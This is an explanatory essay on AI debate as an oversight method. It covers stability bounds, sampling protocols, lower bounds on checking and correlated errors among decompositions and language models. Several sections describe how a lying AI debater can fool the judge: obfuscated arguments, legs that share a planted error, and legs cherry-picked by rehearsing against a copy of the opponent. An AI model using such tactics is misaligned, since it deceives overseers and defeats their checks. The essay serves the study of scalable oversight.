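A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if someone reversed all of them at once, would reverse the answer to the parent. Any 17 of Alice's 66 papers form one. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and solve this linear program:

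maximise the sum of all w_B, such that for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity. It equals ρ because ε × w_B can be read as the probability that the adversary corrupts exactly the subclaims in B. The constraint then limits each subclaim's error rate to ε, and ε times the sum is the probability that the parent comes out wrong.

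Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight v_i of zero or more:

minimise the sum of all v_i, such that in every sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims add up to at least 1.

Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in the dual. If the parent is false, the subclaims that Alice got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse her answer. That block has weight at least 1 and the total weight is ρ, so Bob picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

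The weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice argues that caffeine improves learning from three subclaims: exam marks measure learning, her meta-analysis shows higher marks, and a large trial shows higher marks. She needs the subclaim about exam marks and at least one of the other two. If she is lying, she can lie about exam marks or about both studies. The best weights are 1 for exam marks and a half for each study, so ρ is 2. Bob then challenges the exam marks half the time and each study a quarter of the time, which gives him at least an even chance of hitting a false subclaim whichever way Alice lied. If he chose evenly among the three, he would catch a lie about exam marks only a third of the time.

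Written out in full, the program can have an enormous number of constraints, since 99 subclaims have more than 10^29 subsets. For threshold rules, though, a short formula replaces it. Suppose Alice says that m subclaims are true and the parent needs t of them. To overturn her answer, at least k = m − t + 1 of the m must be false. Giving each of the m a weight of 1/k satisfies the dual, with a total of m/k. In the original program, spreading equal weight over every set of k subclaims among the m also gives a total of m/k. Since the two totals agree, neither can be improved, and

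ρ = m / (m − t + 1).

For a majority of 99 papers, t is 50:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | False subclaims a liar needs | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

If all q subclaims must hold, ρ equals q. If any one is enough, ρ is 1 however many Alice lists, because when the parent is false, all the subclaims are false, so whichever one Bob picks is false.

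Denying a claim can be much harder than asserting it. If Alice says that at least one of 20 trials found side effects, ρ is 1, but if she says that none did, ρ is 20, because a single trial that found them would prove her wrong. The formula covers denials if m is the number of subclaims she says are false and t is the number that must be false for her denial to hold.

### A debate that samples

Li and colleagues turn this calculation into a set of debate rules. The parties fix the combining rule, the depth d and a limit on ρ before the debate. For example, they could set a limit of 4 for a tree with two levels.

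Alice first claims that most of the 99 papers support the effect. She then answers a subclaim for each paper, saying that 66 support the effect and 33 do not. If applying the combining rule to these answers does not give her original answer, she loses immediately. Here 66 is more than half of 99, so she passes this check.

Bob next computes ρ from the rule and her answers. If ρ exceeds the limit, Alice loses, whether or not her claim is true. With 66 papers ρ is 3.9, which is allowed, but with 65 it would be 65/16, or 4.06, and she would lose. Bob can run this test without reading any of the papers or knowing which ones support the effect.

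He then draws a subclaim at random, using the weights from the dual program. For a majority, each of the 66 is equally likely. If he draws paper 31, Alice must defend the subclaim that paper 31 is sound and supports the effect. She splits it into three: the study assigned students at random, it measured final exams, and the caffeine group did better. All three must hold, so ρ is 3, and Bob picks one of them at random. The one he picks is a leaf, so the judge checks it, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

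Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's opening answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d, whatever strategy she uses. The proof follows a false answer down the tree:

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she has passed both tests. At least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because the combining rule would turn correct answers into a correct answer for the parent. Her wrong answers form a sensitive block, since correcting all of them would change the result. The dual weights of that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend that answer at the next level. After d levels, the chance that she is still defending a wrong answer, or has already failed a test, is at least (1/ρ)^d. If she is still defending a wrong answer at the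 leaf, the judge sees it and Alice loses.

The same reasoning gives a better figure when some levels are more stable than others, because the chances at each level multiply. In the example, Bob's chance of catching a false opening claim is at least 1 in 3.9 × 3, or about 1 in 12, although the tree has 297 leaves. In a tree three levels deep, with every claim resting on a two-thirds majority of 99, there are 970,299 leaves and ρ^d is about 59.

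A single debate will usually miss a lie, so a judge who wants near certainty has to run on the order of ρ^d debates. Choosing subclaims at random gives Bob a minimum chance of catching the lie. If he can see which subclaim is false, he can challenge that one instead.

The lower bound matters most for obfuscated arguments. In the RSA-2048 example, both halves of each range must be free of factors, so ρ is 2 at every split. After ten splits, the bound is 1 in 1,024, the same chance Bob had when he was guessing. The rules penalize the argument and limit Alice's splitting to the agreed depth, but they don't make the argument easier to refute.

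The limit on ρ and the depth together also cap the length of an argument in which every step must hold. With a limit of 4, Alice can offer at most four such subclaims at a time, so two levels allow 16 steps. Breaking the steps into pairs would not help, because 16 steps would then need four levels, and 2^4 is again 16.

Prover-estimator debate, the earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which Bob assigns probabilities to subclaims, also requires stability. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The sampling protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob can follow the same procedure against any opponent.

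### What the rules ask of an honest Alice

Li and colleagues also prove completeness, meaning that an honest Alice always wins if, at every claim the debate might reach, she has a decomposition within the limit and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover an honest Alice who makes mistakes on subclaims.

Suppose that Alice's claim about the 99 papers is true, but that she has misread 5 of the 66 she cites. Her conclusion still holds, since the other 61 papers support it. But Bob draws one of the five in 7.6% of debates, and Alice then loses because the rules don't let her reply that the error was harmless. A liar in her position would lose at least 26% of the time. A judge could tell the two apart by comparing how often each loses over many debates, but a judge who rejects a claim after one lost debate will reject many true claims.

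A limit of 4 on ρ also leaves an honest Alice with no winning answer when between 34 and 65 papers support the effect, because she can win only by claiming that at least 66 papers support it or that at least 66 do not. If the true number is 60 and she says so, ρ is 5.5 and she loses at once. If she claims 66 by misreporting six papers, she loses only 9% of the time in a single debate. Her opening answer is correct either way, but in this range the rules reward exaggerating the evidence for it.

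### Checking without an opponent

In the sampling protocol, Bob only solves a linear program and makes a random draw, both of which a judge with a computer could do. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second debater. A single AI system, the prover, has to convince a checker who can put only a few questions to a human or a database. The paper calls a computation *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the answers from the human or database never changes the result. (This ε is a share of all the answers, whereas the ε in the definition of stability is an error rate.) When a computation is ε-robust, the checker can test a random sample of the answers, since a false result requires many false answers.

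The prover supplies both the questions and the answers, and in a long computation the later questions depend on earlier answers. A lying prover could therefore wait to see which entries the checker picks and then invent suitable ones. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover send checksums, short numbers computed from the whole list, before the checker picks anything. The prover must then show that the entries it reveals fit those checksums and follow from the earlier steps. In their most efficient version, which assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power, the checker asks roughly 1/ε questions.

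Robustness is close to stability, but it treats all the answers alike. In the example of the 99 papers, a checker who samples from all 99 has a 17% chance (17/99) of finding a false answer. Bob's chance is 26% because he ignores the 33 papers that Alice concedes. Li and colleagues describe robustness as the special case of bounded sensitivity in which every answer has equal weight. Neither protocol replaces the other, because Chen and colleagues' protocol needs the whole computation fixed at the start, whereas Alice builds her tree as the debate proceeds.

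### No protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, cleverer rules cannot catch the liar with fewer questions. Their setting favors the judge. An honest Bob and the judge act as a single checker, which sees the whole tree from the start, can choose each question based on previous answers, and can talk to Alice without limit. The checker can put at most n questions to human judgment.

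Suppose every claim above the leaves has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. For any such checker, there is another way for the humans to answer the leaf questions that reverses the answer at the root, and the checker's chance of accepting Alice's claim differs between the two cases by at most n × ρ^−d. A checker that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases therefore needs

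n ≥ (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

questions. For the tree with three levels of two-thirds majorities, a checker that is right 90% of the time has to ask at least 47.

The proof constructs a lie where the checker is least likely to look. However a checker divides its attention among the leaf questions, a sensitive block gets at most a 1/ρ share on average over the optimal block weights, so at least one block gets no more than that. Choosing such a block at the root, then a similarly neglected block under each claim in it, and so on down the tree, gives a set of leaves that receives at most a ρ^−d share. Reversing the judge's answers on those leaves reverses the root, and the checker can notice only if one of its n questions falls among them.

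The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Li and colleagues note that an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, needs only one question to the judge, but the debaters have to work through all q^d leaves.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can ask for a verdict but cannot inspect how a person reaches it. Results are far stronger for ordinary computations that the checker can inspect. A single prover with unlimited computing power can then convince a checker with limited computing power of any true claim in PSPACE, without a second debater. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to carry over to human judgment, since a protocol would need something like the code that produces the judgment. Chen and colleagues avoid this limit when the answers follow a polynomial of low degree. A lie about one value of such a polynomial forces lies about many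 others, so the checker needs only one question. Nobody has shown that human verdicts have this kind of structure.

The leaf questions must also differ from each other. If ten subclaims must all hold but each comes down to the same question, the answer to that question decides all ten leaves.

The theorem applies to a particular tree, but the same claim may have another decomposition with a lower ρ, which Alice has an incentive to find. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since their proof lets her use any strategy.

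### Why extra legs need not help

In the most common case, extra arguments, or legs, for a claim do not make a lie easier to find, even if spare papers do. Li and colleagues do not consider several legs for one claim, but this result follows from their definitions.

Suppose each leg is a chain of s steps that must all hold, and that Alice says every step is true. If the claim is false, she can put a single flaw in each leg that has to fail. Bob draws one step at random from all the legs:

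| Rule | Steps in the tree | Fewest flaws a liar needs | Chance of drawing a flaw | With s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg | s | 1 | 1/s | 5% |
| Three legs, any suffices | 3s | 3 | 1/s | 5% |
| Three legs, majority | 3s | 2 | 1/(1.5s) | 3.3% |
| Three legs, all must hold | 3s | 1 | 1/(3s) | 1.7% |

When any one leg is enough to establish a claim, adding legs doesn't change Bob's chance of catching a false one. With three legs, Alice needs three times as many flaws but has three times as many places to put them, and the same holds for any number of legs. Under majority, she needs flaws in only two of the three legs, so some of Bob's search goes to a leg with no flaws. As the number of legs grows, his chance falls towards 1/(2s), half what it would be with one leg. If the legs share no leaf questions, the lower bound shows that no other way of sampling does better.

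A second leg makes a flaw easier to catch if it is shorter than the first. Suppose Alice offers a 100-step meta-analysis and a 5-step argument from one large trial, and says that either would settle the question. If the claim is false, both legs contain a flaw, so Bob can ignore the meta-analysis and draw only from the five steps, which raises his chance of finding a flaw from 1% to 20%. In general, ρ under "any suffices" is the length of the shortest leg. However, Alice could have offered the short leg alone, and a liar has no reason to offer it at all unless a limit on ρ rules out the long one.

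Bob's chance of catching a false claim depends on the share of subclaims that must be false when the conclusion is false. Suppose a leg consists of 20 observations, any 11 of which would establish it, and Alice says that all 20 hold. If the conclusion is false, at least 10 of the observations must be false, so ρ is 2 and Bob finds a false one at least half the time. If the leg instead had 20 steps that must all hold, only one might be false, and he would find it 5% of the time. The two legs are the same length, but the first has redundancy inside it.

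This also limits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects a step against one careless reader. But in a chain of s steps with each question asked r times, changing a majority of the answers about one step is enough to change the result. That majority is slightly more than r/2 of the r × s answers, so the fraction of changed answers that the chain can tolerate is below 1/(2s), no matter how often the questions are repeated. For a chain of 100 steps, that is less than 0.5%, and a checker relying on spot checks would need to ask at least about 200 questions.

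Formal proofs allow better redundancy. The PCP theorem, a result of the 1990s about probabilistically checkable proofs, shows how to rewrite any conventional proof so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen places will probably notice if the statement is false. The rewriting spreads any error across much of the text. This requires each step to be an explicit calculation, which a black-box human verdict is not. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover works for every computation that consults a black box. The obstacle is the kind of argument discussed here, where the result depends on every one of many answers and the checker therefore has to check them all.

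### Which arguments can be made stable

Li and colleagues think the limit on ρ is reasonable in its own right. They would be "very suspicious" of an argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgment. The judge's errors add up over a long argument, just as Alice's slips do. If 50 subclaims must all hold and the judge is right about each one 99% of the time, independently, the chance of 50 correct verdicts is about 61%. The judge would therefore have little confidence in the argument, even if it were honest and fully expanded.

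That is a reason to distrust the argument, but the claim may still be true. Barnes and Christiano made a similar distinction in 2020. They wrote that if debaters cannot find flaws in large arguments, a judge can trust an argument only when random search would expose a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They were more pessimistic than Li and colleagues because they believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

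Barnes and Christiano's reason is that an expert may be entitled to 90% confidence in an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over many cases, but can't rely on these to convince a layperson step by step. The explicit argument becomes long and easy to break even when the answer is right, as in their physics trees. They thought experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write a checkable argument for that confidence in a reasonable time.

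They describe two ways forward if they are right. One is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. The other is to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer by debate. Neither depends on making arguments more stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that the claims worth debating might fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, while scientific and legal conclusions usually rest on a body of uncertain evidence. The rules could then require debaters to write their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest.

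Checking calculations by computer could help a lot when an argument mixes calculations with informal claims. Suppose Alice's case has 13 steps that must all hold, and 10 of them are calculations. Once a computer has checked those 10, she can lie only about the other three steps or about whether the formal statements mean the same as the informal ones, which someone still has to judge. If one such judgment covers all 10 calculations, ρ drops from 13 to 4. Many arguments are harder to divide this way. For example, nearly all the steps in the physics arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano are informal claims about forces, pressure and energy.

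Another proposal is to make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention voting over many pieces of evidence for each subclaim, but note that the pieces must be independent, which their protocol does not check. Suppose ten subclaims must all hold and Alice supports each with 66 papers out of 99. If each of those papers is wrong independently 10% of the time, each majority fails about once in 5,000 cases, and at least one of the ten fails about 0.2% of the time. But if a liar can arrange the errors, voting does not help. The ten subclaims must still all hold, so ρ is 10 at the top level, and the level of papers below multiplies it by 3.9.

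The safety case sketch from UK AISI suggests that a more general conversion might be possible, from an unstable computation M to a stable one, M*. M expands every subclaim and asks a simulated human judge about every leaf. This would take impossibly long, and debate only approximates it, so M's answers have to be robust to small errors. A developer who relied on M* would have to show that it gives roughly the same answers as M.

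The limit on ρ is already a crude conversion of this sort. It replaces "a majority of 99 papers" with "at least 66 one way or the other" and leaves everything in between unanswered. For a chain of steps, the result about legs rules out the simplest candidates for M*, since neither repeating the steps nor adding more chains of the same length lowers ρ. A workable M* would have to rest on different evidence, so that a false conclusion conflicts with that evidence in many places.

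Everyone in this dispute agrees that instability reduces usefulness before it reduces safety. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim when the argument for it is unstable, and according to the sketch, unstable questions are expected to produce no answer. A system that declines to answer does little harm, but it is of little use if most important questions are unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

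According to the UK AISI sketch, researchers have yet to test how often real questions have stable decompositions. In the sketch's diagram of its safety argument, the box for evidence that M is stable is empty.

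## When several decompositions share the same error

Adding legs helped because it made it less likely that every leg would fail. An honest ten-step leg fails 18.3% of the time, but three such legs all fail only 0.6% of the time if their failures are independent. Alice's legs may not be independent, because the large trial she offers as a second leg may also be one of the studies in her meta-analysis. A mistake in recording the trial's marks would then damage both legs.

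### What independence requires

Two legs are *independent* if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, the success or failure of one leg does not change the probability that the other holds up. If H₁ and H₂ are the events that the first and second legs hold up, then

P(H₁ and H₂ | claim true) = P(H₁ | claim true) × P(H₂ | claim true),

and the same equation must hold when the claim is false. For two legs, this is the same as having errors that are uncorrelated given the truth of the claim.

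The definition has to condition on whether the claim is true, because any two useful legs agree more often than chance would predict. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and each leg holds 82% of the time when it is true and 10% when it is false. Each leg then holds 46% of the time overall. If the legs err independently once the truth is fixed, both hold 34% of the time, well above the 21% given by multiplying their overall rates. That excess is harmless because it comes from the truth of the claim, and only agreement beyond it is harmful.

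With three or more legs, checking them for independence in pairs is not enough. Suppose three legs have four equally likely outcomes, one in which none fails and three in which a different pair fails. Each leg fails half the time and any given pair fails together a quarter of the time, as they would if the legs were independent. But a majority fails three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for fully independent legs.

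Decompositions can look different without being independent. If Alice rewords her meta-analysis, every error in it remains. Using new subclaims helps more, but the meta-analysis and the large trial may both depend on the assumption that exam marks measure learning. Two authors who have never met may have learned the same wrong rule for pooling studies from the same textbook. However, a single author can make largely independent errors, as one small model did on the Towers of Hanoi.

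Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a condition of this kind to show that stable decompositions exist. Their proof requires s pieces of evidence for every question in the argument that the judge must answer. Each piece must be right with probability at least 1 − ε/4n, whatever answers the other pieces give, where n is the length of the original problem in bits. For a problem of 1,000 bits and an ε of 10%, each piece can have an error rate of at most 1 in 40,000. They could also start from evidence that is right only two thirds of the time and use more of it.

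Given enough such evidence, taking a majority for each question yields a decomposition with a stability ρ of 1/2, so errors halve at each level up the tree. That result depends on the 2025 definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, an adversary can make all the subclaims wrong at once, so the parent is wrong as often as they are and ρ cannot fall below 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warn that querying the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent.

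### If a tenth of the errors are shared

In the ten-step argument, Alice checks each step three times and goes with the majority, and each check is wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the argument fails 1.2% of the time. Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors have a common cause, such as a misprint in the table that all three checks consult. Then all three checks of a step go wrong together 0.2% of the time, and otherwise each goes wrong independently about 1.8% of the time.

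A step now fails about 0.3% of the time, with 0.2% from shared errors and 0.1% from two separate errors that coincide. Over ten steps the failure rate is 2.9%. Adding checks reduces only the 0.1%. Five checks per step bring the ten-step rate down to 2.04%, and no number of checks can bring it below 1 − 0.998^10, or 1.98%.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Failure rate, three checks per step | Lowest rate with any number of checks |
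|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| All | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Shared errors affect whole legs in the same way. If a tenth of leg failures are shared, three honest ten-step legs all fail 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% if none are, so a rule under which any one leg suffices rejects nearly four times as many true claims. When all three legs must hold, shared errors lead the judge to accept more false claims. A liar whose legs each pass 10% of the time gets all three past the judge 1.1% of the time if a tenth of those successes are shared, compared with 0.1% if none are.

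*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post that no specialist in debate has checked, according to its author, applies this to the majority vote of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Suppose all the evidence for a subclaim shares a hidden flaw. When the flaw is active, every piece is wrong, and otherwise every piece is right. A judge who examines any single piece finds the same error rate as in an honest piece, but the vote fails exactly as often as one piece does, however many pieces Alice collects.

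The post also measures how much evidence correlated pieces are worth. If the errors of any two pieces have correlation r, then s pieces carry as much information about the average as

s / (1 + (s − 1) × r)

independent ones. This never exceeds 1/r, so a correlation of 0.01 caps the value of any amount of evidence at 100 independent pieces.

An adversary can do more damage than a flaw that ruins every piece at once, contrary to the claim that such a flaw is the worst possible case. She needs to corrupt only just over half the pieces to overturn a majority, so she can use the rest of her errors on other occasions. If each piece may be wrong 2% of the time, corrupting all of them together overturns the vote 2% of the time, while corrupting a different bare majority each time overturns it nearly 4% of the time. The stability formula gives the same answer, since ρ is close to 2 for a unanimous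 vote among many papers.

### Programs written separately

Engineers tested the assumption that errors are independent long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *multi-version programming*, several teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked independently, all using the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

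At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, which happened on two inputs, so a majority vote of all 27 would still have been right every time. But an engineer who multiplied failure rates to calculate the reliability of a smaller system would have greatly overestimated it.

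Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown why separate work need not produce independent errors. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other will still tend to fail on the hard ones. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input, two versions fail together with probability

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The second term disappears only if every input is equally hard.

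The same calculation applies to Alice's ten steps. Suppose nine of them are trivial and one goes wrong 20% of the time, so the average error rate is still 2%. She checks each step three times, independently. Her argument still fails 10.4% of the time, nearly nine times as often as when the steps are equally hard. The common cause here is the difficulty of the step, even if the checks share no document or author.

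### Safety arguments with more than one leg

In *Multi-Legged Arguments*, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood (2003) extended the idea from programs to engineers' arguments about programs. An engineer might support the claim that a reactor's shutdown software is reliable with two legs, statistical testing and a mathematical proof about the code. If each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. But both legs may depend on the same specification, and if that is wrong, the proof and the tests can both succeed while the software does the wrong thing.

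In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and David Wright (2007) modelled an idealised safety argument with two legs, testing and verification. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of the uncertain quantities in an argument with a probability for each given the ones it depends on. In one reasonably plausible setting, adding the second leg cut doubt about the claim to a third. In others, adding a second leg that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it. They took no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

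A simpler model than theirs shows how good news can lower confidence. Say the judge gives even odds that caffeine improves learning. Trials of caffeine come out positive 10% of the time if it does nothing, and either 60% or 30% of the time if it works, depending on their size. There may also be a 10% chance that all the trials used the same faulty marking software, which makes every trial positive whatever the truth. The judge's confidence after one, two and three positive trials, with no negative ones, is:

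| Chance that a trial detects a real effect | Chance of a shared fault | One positive | Two positives | Three positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 86% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 77% | 80% | 74% |
| 30% | None | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 30% | 10% | 66% | 62% | 55% |

With larger trials and possibly faulty software, the second positive result raises the judge's confidence by three percentage points, compared with eleven if the results were independent, and the third lowers it. With smaller trials, even the second lowers it. Small trials would rarely all succeed without a software fault, even if caffeine worked, so a run of successes suggests there is one. As the run grows, the judge's confidence falls back towards its initial 50%.

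A debate judge who sees three of Alice's decompositions hold up has to make the same calculation. The judge must estimate how likely the decompositions are to share an error, and cannot get that estimate from the decompositions themselves.

### Language models make the same mistakes

If Alice is a language model or a team of them, we can measure how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions and the other with answers from 71 models to 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%.

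Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. For two models from different companies, the regression on the smaller leaderboard predicts about 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

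Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

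A vote fails when several voters err on the same question and choose the same wrong answer. Agreement among wrong answers measures only the second condition. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 difficult ones, that all 37 models tested answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Some of these questions may have mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

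*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect of shared errors on an actual vote. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. All 15 models missed 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 63. If their errors had been independent, even 15 models that were each right only half the time would all have missed only about one question in 33,000. Weak models may account for part of the vote's low score, since a simple majority counts every model equally.

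These tests measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. They do not measure the shared fraction for a step in a debate, which would be lower for mechanical steps like those in the Towers of Hanoi. If Alice's steps are more like questions of Colombian law, the lower rows of the table on shared causes are a better guide than the upper ones, and asking the same model three times is a weak check on a wrong belief it holds.

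### When one debater writes every leg

All the measurements so far come from programmers or models trying to be right. A lying Alice chooses her errors, and under most rules she also writes all the decompositions, so she can put the same error in each.

Barnes and Christiano's procedure for building obfuscated arguments shows how easily a debater can make several decompositions share the same error. After enough rounds, they write, she is either defending something true or has collected many false but substantive claims that the debate lets her assume. She can then easily use those claims to defend a false conclusion.

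The procedure doesn't limit the debater to one argument. If she can think of three suitable subclaims in each of ten rounds, she has 3^10, or 59,049, routes to the same false answer. They would differ in wording and largely in content, and a judge who counted supporting arguments would be impressed by them.

Obfuscated legs might even satisfy the definition of independence. If the claim is false, each could get past Bob 95% of the time regardless of what happened to the others. A surviving leg's value as evidence depends on the chance that it survives if the claim is true divided by the chance that it survives if the claim is false. When honest and obfuscated legs both survive 95% of the time, this ratio is 1, and no number of surviving legs should change the judge's confidence in the claim.

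The ratio can also fall below 1. If each step of an honest 100-step leg has a 1% chance of error and Bob finds every error, the leg survives 37% of the time. Suppose an obfuscated leg survives 95% of the time. A judge who knows these rates and starts at even odds should put the probability that the debater is honest at 28% after one surviving leg and 5% after three. Long arguments without a visible flaw would then be more typical of a liar than of an honest debater who makes ordinary mistakes. A real judge would not know these rates, so could not tell which way to adjust.

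Alice can also choose which legs to present. Suppose only one in ten of her false legs would pass, but she can predict which ones by rehearsing against a copy of Bob. She drafts about 30 and presents the three that work. An honest Alice with ten-step legs would need to draft fewer than four to get three that pass. The judge sees three good legs in both cases, so the judge can't learn anything from the number without knowing how many Alice discarded. Readers of published trials need to know about the unpublished ones for the same reason.

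### Combining evidence that may be correlated

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this problem defeats existing oversight methods on some of the questions where people most want to use them. They consider using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research has to combine many separate studies into a single probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing its own goals.

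Those studies will share assumptions, methods and reviewers. If the same model writes them, they will also share its training data and blind spots. In one of their examples, ten papers each give evidence that a new system is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that invalidates all ten papers. An assessor who treats the papers as independent would estimate the chance that all ten are misleading at far below 5%, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

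Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine such evidence. Debate treats an argument as a deduction, but the subclaims in a safety assessment are probabilistic, and their combined weight depends on how their errors are related. A group of papers can also be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, as with the three legs that failed in pairs. The dependence can change suddenly if a new system gains an ability that all the papers assumed it lacked.

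Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem. In the corrected version, Bob gives a joint probability distribution over all possible sets of answers to the subclaims, which can express correlations between them. Suppose ten subclaims must all hold and Bob gives each a 90% chance. The chance that all ten hold is 35% if they are independent and as high as 90% if they are either all true or all false, and Bob's joint distribution fixes his estimate of this chance. But the paper's bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, because it depends on the cube of the number of possible sets of answers, which doubles each time.

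The combining rule remains a difficulty because it must still be a fixed function of true and false answers, and nobody has one that takes ten correlated papers and returns the right verdict on a system's safety. Alice could add a subclaim such as "these ten papers do not share a decisive assumption", but the judge would have to assess it. Bowkis and colleagues expect some subtasks of this kind to remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree.

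In their post on the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately judge if they are independent, and leave the question open. In a comment, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, gives an example where it is hard even to imagine what the evidence would be. The debaters must argue about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer the judge a different proof of X that is correct but that no textbook would use, so checking its steps does not help.

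The debaters are left arguing about which proof is more natural, or which one an author would choose for students. An argument from simplicity and an argument from custom would probably draw on the same mathematical taste. Pfau proposed using a collection of such questions to test how often stable arguments exist, because the questions resemble requests for research advice.

In the same discussion, though, Barnes wrote that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and that they could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Someone could test this on the same physics questions.

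Irving added that independent evidence is easy to construct if nobody has to be able to supply it. One can rewrite a problem as a polynomial whose values check each other, like the polynomials that let Chen and colleagues' checker make a single query. But Alice would have to know the values at points that don't correspond to any question anyone can answer. The protocol rules this out by requiring that she be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

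### Ways to make the legs differ

One possible rule is to let Bob choose the second decomposition. Alice would present her own leg, then have to answer subclaims that Bob wrote. This works well against the factoring trick. Bob would ignore Alice's ranges and ask her whether a standard test reports that RSA-2048 is composite, and whether the proof of the test's reliability is correct. She would have to deny one of these. A computer can run the test, and if she disputes the proof, she has to name a step that the judge can check.

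The same rule would let a dishonest Bob defeat an honest Alice. If she correctly says that the number is composite, he can ask whether its smallest factor is below some number X, which she cannot answer. If Alice is allowed to decline unfair questions, a lying Alice will decline the ones that would expose her, so the judge has to decide which questions are fair. The physics debates had already let each side build its own argument, and that did not solve the problem.

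Bob's choice would also do little about Alice's honest mistakes. She still answers the subclaims, so if she misunderstands how to pool studies, she will repeat the mistake in any decomposition that involves pooling.

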